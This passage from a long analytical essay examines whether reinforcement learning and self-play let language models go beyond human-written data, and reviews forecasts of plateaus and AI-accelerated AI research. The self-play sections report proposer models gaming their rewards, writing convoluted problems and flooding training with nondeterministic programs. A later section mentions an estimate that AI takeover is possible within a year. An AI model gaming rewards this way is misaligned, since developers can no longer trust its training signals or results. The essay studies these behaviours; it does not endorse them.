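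Earlier training may matter in ways that neither measurement captures. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pre-training and found that it improved pass@k at both small and large k. When they first fine-tuned the models on worked answers, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated abilities the models already had. Many of the trained models that outsiders can study have been fine-tuned this way.

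### Transfer between domains

Amodei expects reinforcement learning on many verifiable tasks to improve a model on other tasks too. The small experiments support a limited version of this. Yuan and colleagues taught some models both the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string functions. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after reinforcement learning on single functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning on a mixture that included combinations of functions. On problems with four numbers, the model trained on the mixture reached about 6%, while the others were near zero.

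A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The transfer therefore required both a general habit of combining steps and knowledge of the new domain. The habit carried over, as the generalization view predicts, but the model also had to have learned the domain's basics, as the coverage view holds. Pre-training might already have taught an advanced language model the basics of most written domains, which would make transfer easier than in a small experiment.

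Yuan and colleagues mention two other studies that fit this explanation. In Logic-RL, models improved at mathematics after practising on logic puzzles. In Guru, reinforcement learning in one domain helped other domains more if pre-training had covered them more thoroughly. If this holds in general, reinforcement learning would help least in domains that people have hardly written about.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much a model must learn about a domain in pre-training for reinforcement learning to help with harder problems in that domain. They wrote the same kinds of arithmetic problem in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and varied how often one setting appeared in pre-training, using it only in the simplest problems. When that setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning did not carry over to harder problems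 in it, although half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. When it made up 1%, the models could learn to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

Very few real subjects make up 1% of the internet. But the threshold may depend on the number of examples instead of their share, in which case a model trained on trillions of tokens would pass it for far more subjects. The experiment kept the total amount of pre-training data fixed, so it can't show which one matters.

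*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on single mathematical skills after practising them, but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on separate skills transfers poorly to tasks that combine them, but that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. This gives developers of AI agents a reason to reward whole workflows, such as looking up a flight and then changing a calendar, as well as individual actions.

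Shen and colleagues tested their maze-trained model on photographs and drawings of real maps without further training. On trail maps, its routes came much closer to the shortest one, and its score fell from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1 is perfect. On city maps, its routes barely changed. On long questions about transit maps, its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 7.5%, while the accuracy of a copy trained on the same mazes by ordinary fine-tuning fell to 4.1%. The transfer is real but modest, and finding a route on a map is much like finding one through a maze.

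A program can check the answers to all these target tasks, so the experiments don't test Amodei's claim that training on verifiable tasks also helps with tasks that are hard to verify.

### Frontier models

Outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons on the leading models of 2026, because the developers keep the base models and training data private. An outsider can measure how well GPT-6 Astra solves a problem, but not how often its base model would solve it, or whether OpenAI had trained it on something similar. Even when a base model is public, as Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers usually don't know which skills it learned in pre-training.

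The published experiments are also much smaller. The largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million. A larger base model can probably solve more problems at least once in a thousand attempts. This gives reinforcement learning more existing ability to concentrate, but it also lets the model earn a first reward on more hard problems. It is therefore unclear whether larger models gain more or less new ability from reinforcement learning.

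On long tasks, whether reinforcement learning adds ability or concentrates it depends on whether one measures single steps or whole projects. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and the base model gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it completes the project about once in 600 million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, the model completes the project 37% of the time. The training has only made the model more consistent at steps it could already do, but the result is a new ability to complete the project, and that ability is what matters for forecasting.

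If a proof depends on a concept that the base model would not propose in any feasible number of attempts, better reliability on the other steps doesn't help, and the verifier has no success to reward. Developers could look for such cases among the problems that their trained models now solve. They could sample the base model many thousands of times on each problem, and also give it partial solutions of different lengths to see which ones it can finish. Qu recommends the second test to find where a model gets stuck. If the base model could finish from every point except the one where the new idea comes in, and the trained model could supply that idea, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had added more than reliability. The developers would also have to show that the idea wasn't in the data they used between testing the base model and testing the trained one.

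## Training on tasks the model sets itself

Reinforcement learning needs problems as well as a verifier, and people usually supply both. A developer who runs short of problems can have the model write its own and learn from the answers that the verifier accepts. If this works, the model's competence might grow past what people have written.

Any model that reliably adds 40-digit numbers already goes beyond human text in a weak sense, because nobody has written down most of those sums. The two views disagree about the stronger claim that a model can teach itself kinds of task that no recombination of human text covers.

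### AlphaZero's closed world

The usual precedent is AlphaZero (2017), a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses the network to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The system plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero became better than any human player although the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe.

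AlphaZero trained on board games, whose rules specify every legal move and its result, so a program can simulate any game exactly and verify who won. Language models usually have neither an exact simulator nor a perfect verifier for their tasks. In a negotiation, for example, no rule book lists the legal moves, and no program can determine for certain who came out ahead. AlphaZero also never had to invent problems of the right difficulty, because it played against itself and its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was.

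AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass people without first learning from them, at least in closed domains. But it is weak evidence for the generalization view, because the games it played against itself covered chess far more densely than human records do, and DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, brought the idea to language models by using Python as the closed world. A code executor, which runs a program and returns its output, serves as the verifier. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one language model acts as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i), with one of the three missing:

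| Type of task | The solver sees | The solver must find | How the executor checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the proposed program on further inputs |

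In each round, the proposer sees a few earlier tasks and a request to write something different. The executor runs each proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver then attempts the remaining tasks and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's average success rate on the task:

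reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds in seven, and zero if it always fails or always succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer's and solver's rewards both update the same model before the next round.

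Zhao and colleagues gave AZR just one example program, which returns its input unchanged, and say the system could have started without it. They then tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all written by people.

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
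| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

AZR's gains in mathematics are striking because it was trained only on code. Models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems improved at mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. Self-set tasks were also almost as effective as human ones. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, AZR averaged 46.8 across coding and mathematics. The best competitor built on the same model was trained on 57,000 curated problems and averaged 48.6.

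But the starting models had already learned a great deal. Before any self-play, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 80.5% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 54% of those in MATH500. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0 in mathematics, almost as high as the version trained by self-play. The 14B Coder model started below the 7B one in mathematics, which suggests the starting scores understate what the models had learned. Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned much less mathematics, gained only 3.4 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better use of what the models had learned from human text.

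### Does self-play go beyond the base model?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied AZR with the 3B and 7B Coder models. AZR beat the base model with few attempts but did worse with many, the same pattern as in the dispute over pass@k. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play lost or added anything there. Chae and colleagues suspect that the variety of the invented tasks preserved the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR does.

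The proposer learned to write harder questions. In a sample of 800 output-prediction questions from different stages of training, the later ones were more difficult and drew longer answers. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell during training, but it fell more slowly in a 3B model with a frozen proposer. The researchers also tried a different reward that was highest when the solver succeeded half the time, but this lowered the final accuracy by 2%.

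Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that AZR remains bounded by its base model. Training only reweights answers that the model samples, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This version of the bound hardly matters in practice, because a language model gives almost every possible answer some probability. A second version covers very unlikely answers and limits how much their combined probability can grow in one training step. But these increases can compound. If each step can raise the probability by 20%, 100 steps can raise it about 80-million-fold.

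The proof also treats each problem's answers separately, so it can't rule out that a curriculum could make a very rare solution common. In self-play, the proposer would have to supply that curriculum.

### Why self-play stalls

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest attempt to build such a proposer. It trains a system to solve as many as possible of 3,323 math problems written in Lean. For each unsolved problem, a model called the Conjecturer writes a related, simpler one. A second model, the Solver, attempts both, and Lean checks the proofs. A third model, the Guide, scores the invented problem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is like AZR's, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of problems. All three models started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

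Within 80 rounds, the system had solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning was projected ever to solve, based on a curve fitted to that method's progress. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, though the reinforcement learning run was only half as long. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more problems than a related 671B model solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which trained on these problems and had eight attempts at each one per round, or 1,600 over the run.

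Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out why earlier self-play methods stall. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer eventually wrote convoluted statements. Over 80% of them ended in alternatives joined by "or", and the average conclusion was nearly ten times the normal length. These problems had the right difficulty but didn't help the Solver with its targets. Freezing the Conjecturer prevented this, but the Solver soon learned to solve everything the frozen Conjecturer could write. With one training method, the Solver's answers became so uniform that it either always solved a given problem or never did, which left the Conjecturer without a reward.

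The most informative change was to stop showing the Conjecturer the unsolved problems and drop the Guide's score. Self-play then did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the Conjecturer still wrote many difficult problems. So the system depended on human mathematics for direction. Its target problems came mostly from a collection of school and undergraduate problems, and the researchers had refined the Guide's instructions by reading the invented problems and noting their flaws.

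Work on other systems points to the same weakness. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a system called R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, because its problems look varied but exercise the same few skills. A model trained with the paper's own method, which measures variety by the skills a problem requires, kept improving for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that the variety of the proposer's problems stagnates early, about when the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this. Rewards alone can't easily fix the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that rewarding a proposer only when the solver fails produces unsolvable noise, while rewarding it only when the solver succeeds produces trivial tasks.

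Self-play has also spread to tasks that take many steps. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment before setting a task there, and the solver earns rewards for completing parts of that task. The system beat the best earlier self-play method by 18.67 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. Training with self-play first and then on human-written tasks worked better than training on human-written tasks alone.

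### Can a closed loop create information?

A more fundamental objection says that no improvement to the proposer can help, because a closed loop has nothing to learn from except itself. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A closed loop computes the trained model from the starting model, the training program and the verifier's rules.
2. Computation cannot add information to its inputs.
3. The starting model got its information from human text.
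4. A new competence requires new information.
5. Therefore, a closed loop can't take a model's competence beyond human text and the verifier's rules.

The first premise is true by definition if the loop receives no outside data. Random sampling does add random bits, but they carry no facts about anything. The second is a theorem. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, then for any computation f

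K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. The third premise is roughly true of base models.

The argument fails at the fourth premise because K ignores how long a program takes to run. By this measure, a trained AlphaZero network contains hardly more information than the rules of chess, the training program and a random seed, because those are enough to reproduce it. Yet nobody can play like AlphaZero just from reading the rules. Similarly, a proof adds almost nothing to K because the axioms already imply the theorem, but nobody can rely on the theorem until someone finds the proof. Computation can produce a new competence by turning what rules and facts already imply into something a person or a model can use.

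Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A simple rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models learned the pattern almost at once under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept learning as they trained longer under a third. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing, so computation can create learnable structure, but it can also create trivial patterns or noise. Similarly, a model that is poor at setting its own tasks proposes ones that are trivial or that it can't learn from.

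In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) goes further and argues that a closed system can master any capability if it has informative feedback that matches the intended goal, broad enough coverage and sufficient resources. His hypothetical example is a system that reads and writes mathematics, checks its proofs in Lean and collects useful lemmas until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. In the proof of November 2026, by contrast, a mathematician steered the work and Claude had learned from human mathematics.

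The reply to the objection doesn't extend to facts that the loop's contents leave open. Let W be whether a particular impurity spoils a reaction, D everything the loop starts with, and M the trained model. M can depend on W only through D, so

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If D is equally compatible with both answers, no amount of self-play will favour the right one. Sometimes known physical laws do imply the answer, and a simulation can find it. But the calculation may be far too expensive, and it may need measured values that nobody has. Then somebody has to run the reaction. Self-play could at most make the model better at choosing which reaction to run.

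### When the verifier is wrong

For self-play to take a model well beyond human text, the verifier has to be sound, the proposer has to generate unfamiliar tasks, and the resulting skill has to transfer outside the training environment. Even in programming, executing the code isn't enough to make a verifier sound, because execution reliably shows what a program does but not what it was supposed to do.

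*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) separated the two kinds of error using a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. In such cases, the model gave wrong answers such as 55 in 61% of samples. Self-play with an executor reduced this error, and a similar one about division, to between 4% and 19%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to misread "at most 7" as "below 7". In self-play, this model wrote a task in English and a program whose output was treated as the correct answer. The program contained the same misreading in every case they checked, so running it confirmed the misreading. After three rounds, the model still gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. This rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the program. That fix requires a model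 without the error, which a developer may not have.

Tasks without a fixed answer can do more damage than wrong answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of programs the models had written. Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% when the training set included only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. This worked even when the models were rewarded for agreeing with their own other answers, with no check that those answers were correct. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. The models filled the training set with programs whose output could change from run to run, so even a reward for correct answers became uninformative.

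When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between how often the solver's answers agreed and how often they were right widened from 0.16 to 0.44. The problem was hard to notice with so few faulty programs, because accuracy on the test questions fell only when the filter let through many more.

Both views predict that a model trained with an unsound verifier will learn the verifier's errors, but they differ on how far those errors spread. The strict coverage view predicts that they affect only near copies of the practised tasks, and the moderate coverage view adds recombinations of those tasks. On the generalization view, the model may learn a wrong general rule and apply it to tasks that look quite different, which would make an unsound verifier more dangerous.

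### When the proposer stays on familiar ground

Even correct answers can teach a wrong rule if the proposer leaves out important cases. After Chauhan and colleagues had partly corrected the model's misreading of "at most", it began to make a new mistake. When asked how many of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 are at most 7, for example, it might also count 9, the nearest number above the limit. It made this mistake in 18% to 38% of samples where the limit was not in the list. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks it had written for itself were of this type, so almost nothing in its practice contradicted the new rule.

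The researchers then asked the model explicitly for lists without the limit. It wrote none in 2,061 usable tasks, while the original model, without the planted error, wrote them in 27% of cases. Both models often changed the task instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count", which made the misreading correct. The fine-tuning examples had always included the limit in the list, which is probably why the fine-tuned model never left it out. A natural gap in human text could have the same effect, since a model is unlikely to propose a kind of problem it has rarely seen.

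A proposer can also set tasks so hard that the solver never succeeds. Neither model then gets any reward, which is the zero-signal problem again. Chauhan and colleagues planted a second error, counting "the k-th smallest" number from zero, and the model made it in almost every sample. In one run, the error barely changed over six rounds, even with correct answers to train on, because the solver produced almost no correct answers to reward.

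Some companies hope that models can explore more widely without human direction. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the start-up Induction Labs says that its method reached up to five times more different states than a fixed strategy. It also claims that a model trained only on this experience, with no human-supervised data at that stage, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a computer terminal. No outside group appears to have checked these claims. Reaching more states also doesn't show that the model learned new skills. R-Zero's problems, for example, were varied but relied on the same skills repeatedly.

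If the proposer can only write familiar kinds of task, the strict coverage view predicts that gains stop once the solver has practised near copies of everything the proposer writes. The moderate view predicts that they stop later, once the solver has mastered the combinations those tasks make available. On the generalization view, practice strengthens general procedures, so performance on unfamiliar tasks should keep rising for a while after the proposer stops producing new kinds of task. Bailey and colleagues' result with a frozen Conjecturer is closer to the coverage view's prediction. Once the Solver had mastered the Conjecturer's problems, self-play was reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. But this result comes from a single 7B model in one domain.

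### When the skill doesn't transfer

AZR's gains in mathematics show that training on programming tasks the model sets itself can improve its performance in another domain. The two domains are fairly close, though, because both require exact reasoning in short steps, and the starting models had been trained on a lot of both.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) trained networks similar to AlphaZero on board games and turned records of their search into written reasoning. Each record names the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply, and the researchers replayed it to make sure the moves were legal. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on these records raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 and its win rate at games it had not practised from 15% to 45%.

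The records contain no mathematics benchmarks, so they can't have extended the model's coverage of algebra or geometry. The result supports the generalization view's claim that a habit of comparing alternatives can carry over to another subject. But the size of the gains depended on the starting model, and the training may have helped the model use mathematics it had already learned, as with AZR. Comparing pass@k before and after the training would help show whether the model also learned to solve new kinds of problem.

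Negotiating a contract or judging whether a historical letter is genuine would be a harder test, because these tasks don't resemble board games or Python programs and their results are hard to verify. A researcher could train one copy of a model by self-play on code and games, and leave another copy unchanged. Both copies would assess a set of letters, seeing only the text and the surrounding correspondence. Archivists would already have established whether each letter was genuine from unpublished evidence, such as a chemical analysis of the ink.

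The coverage view predicts that the trained copy would do little or no better than the other. That result would count against the generalization view, although its proponents could reply that the practice was too narrow. They would then have to predict that transfer grows as models practise in more numerous and varied environments. If it doesn't grow, self-play could still take models past human ability in mathematics and parts of programming, but developers would need a separate closed world, with its own rules and verifier, for each new domain.

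## The argument for a plateau and the forecasts

If developers have to build a separate closed world for each new domain, progress outside mathematics and programming will be slow and expensive. Some critics of language models go further and expect a plateau. The version of their argument that relies on limited coverage runs:

1. A model's competence stays within the coverage of its training data.
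2. Human-written coverage stops growing where frontier work needs it.
3. Reinforcement learning and self-generated tasks don't widen coverage.
4. Frontier work needs competence outside coverage.
5. Therefore, capability in frontier work levels off near the best that people have written.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises don't establish the conclusion, because they leave out some sources of data. Developers can also pay specialists to write down what they know, record people at work, or buy measurements from laboratories. The argument needs a further premise that none of this widens coverage enough to prevent a plateau.

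The argument may also use "coverage" in two senses. Premise 1 is most plausible for compositional coverage, since models clearly do recombine what they have learned. Premise 2 is about the supply of text, but a little new text can add a lot of compositional coverage. In the example field with 1,000 skills, ten new ones would add 30 million possible chains of three. Compositional coverage can therefore keep growing after the supply of text has almost stopped growing.

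Even if coverage stopped growing, capability might not level off near the best human work. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, mentions research in which language models trained on the games of weak chess players played at a higher level than any game they had learned from. Suppose 60% of weak players find the right move in each position. A model that always picks the most common move would find the right one every time, using only moves found in its training data. A model could also level off well below the best human work if that work is too rare in the data to learn from.

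The premises also do not imply that models are close to the ceiling. A model that becomes more reliable at familiar steps can complete much longer projects, so capability could rise for years even if coverage stays fixed.

The argument for a plateau supports a narrower conclusion. If nothing widens compositional coverage, models will never become competent at tasks outside it, though they may keep improving at every task inside it. How much this limit matters depends on how much valuable work lies outside that coverage.

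### How well the premises hold

GPT-5.4's success with esoteric programming languages is evidence against premise 1, at least in its strict form. A defender can reply that the model recombined familiar parts, for instance by writing Python that generates Brainfuck. But this reply weakens premise 4, because the more achievements count as recombination, the less frontier work remains outside coverage. Carlini thinks creating new knowledge may be the last barrier for language models, but also finds that barrier hard to state formally.

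Premise 2 leaves out the revenue that better models bring in. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which this revenue pays for more data, which improves the models further. A defender of the premise can answer that experts can only write down what somebody already knows. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, adds that models lack data from practice in many fields, and that simulation doesn't solve this. Both replies have force, but human researchers will keep publishing, so on the coverage view models would improve at about the pace of human research. They would level off relative to people, but users would still see them get better every year.

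Premise 3 is doubtful for tasks where a verifier can check the model's work. In small experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills, and in 2026 models trained this way solved open problems in mathematics. Defenders of the premise can point out that self-play tends to stall without human direction and that most work has no verifier. The premise is therefore much stronger for negotiation or management than for programming.

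Premise 4 matters most for AI research itself. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models are good at, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains. If he is right, models could improve AI without a new concept. They might even find an algorithm that learns a domain from very few examples, which would make premises 1 and 2 matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but also find it plausible that AI agents will make many small improvements and remain worse at such breakthroughs.

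### Why neither view gives a forecast alone

Neither view fixes the pace of progress, because both leave open how much money and computing power developers will have.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough idea of how much computing matters. It combines scores from 37 benchmarks on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute is worth about 15 points:

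gain in points ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given capability. The paper cites estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, which adds 16 to 18 points. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the gain would fall to 7 points a year.

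That would be a severe slowdown even if coverage had no limit. The slowdown could be worse, because some algorithmic improvements only help at larger scale. A company that kept spending the same billions every year could still see its progress slow, because the current trend depends on inputs that multiply. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, extrapolated compute, power and data to 2030 in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, and judged that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome. Politics could still be an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

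### Capability trends in 2026

The index showed no plateau through September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out long chains of thought before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch. The earlier trend predicted about 165 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose by about 16 points a year.

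A plateau would be slow to show in this index. Epoch's interval for January 1, 2027 runs from 166 to 176, and the record would still fall within it even if no model had beaten Astra by then.

Time horizons also became hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. It estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%.

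In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. Estimating the horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, requires enough tasks that the model fails. If it succeeds at most of the longest ones, a few results can shift the estimate a lot. These tasks therefore would not show whether the horizon has since doubled several times or stopped growing.

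The tasks are also narrower than a job. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that they are well-scoped and easy to score, and recommends against extrapolating much past one month of work. A model that passes a month-long test of this kind might be able to do a new employee's first project, but the result would be weak evidence about how it would handle work that depends on unwritten context or has no clear measure of success.

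### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies report that their models do a growing share of the research used to develop new models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

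Outside researchers at METR then examined Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, they found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Critics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. However, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup of late 2025.

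Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. If the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead, the ratio is 1.4. The scores are uncertain by several points, and about 3 points of the later gain came from catching up with OpenAI. They are therefore consistent with Anthropic's progress having sped up, though probably by less than a factor of two by summer 2026.

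Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a speedup would sustain itself, with AI progress accelerating even if staff and computing stopped growing. In their model this requires

r × e × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They set r to 1 because efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the slope from before, and e is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more ECI point. The condition holds if e is above about 15%.

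They estimate e from staff reports. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity when it came out, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the researchers think even this is too high. A rate of 15% per point would require about a twelvefold gain.

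Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The two estimates are closer than they look, because most of the difference comes from whose reports of their own productivity one believes. METR surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger.

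Both estimates are averages over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the current value could be higher. If the loop can't sustain itself, progress still needs growing inputs from outside, but that doesn't imply a plateau.

AI progress could also speed up briefly and then slow. If training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI agents can improve only one of them, even making that part free would only halve the total cost. Using many agents may not solve this problem. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that more parallel agents solve many problems faster but help much less on harder ones.

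Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be limited to a narrow set of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that most of the economy needs, and suggest that missing data could hold back the broader ones while the narrow ones improve quickly. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks. Progress could therefore plateau in fields without verifiers while AI research advances very fast.

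### What the published forecasts assume

The view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is closest to premise 1. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His claim is about a type of model and gives no date, so further progress on benchmarks can't refute it. It would be easier to test if he named a task that such models will fail. Reed's forecast relies on premises 2 and 3, because it requires practice data to remain scarce even after AI research is automated.

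The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. His forecast is based on the cost of computing, so such a slowdown could happen even if the generalization view is right, and it would not show that models had reached the limit of their coverage.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The forecasters may have had quite different reasons for their dates, so the medians can't be attributed to one premise. The definition also requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every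 mainly non-physical occupation, so a single field with thin coverage could delay the date by decades. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, relies on the opposite of premises 3 and 4. It calls METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, though it admits the measure has flaws. In early 2026, one of its forecasters lowered the time horizon he thinks a model needs to automate coding from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The forecast therefore depends on both the measured trend and a judgement about how test results carry over to real work.

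METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as more cautious than the AI Futures Project's view. The post also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Forecasts like these assume that gains on well-specified tasks will carry over to research as a whole, and perhaps to much else.

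The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. It doesn't commit to any of the premises above.

Some of these forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. AI could automate most AI research in 2028 and, if a few dozen occupations lack both written records and verifiers, still fall short of the institute's definition in 2045. Someone who holds the moderate coverage view could accept both dates.

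### Earlier forecasts of a plateau

Several earlier claims about a limit have come due:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction won't produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs (Carlini's own view around 2021) | Failed |
| High-quality English text runs out by 2024 | Failed as a limit on progress |
| Nothing much better than GPT-4 is coming (common in 2024) | Looked right for about a year, then failed |
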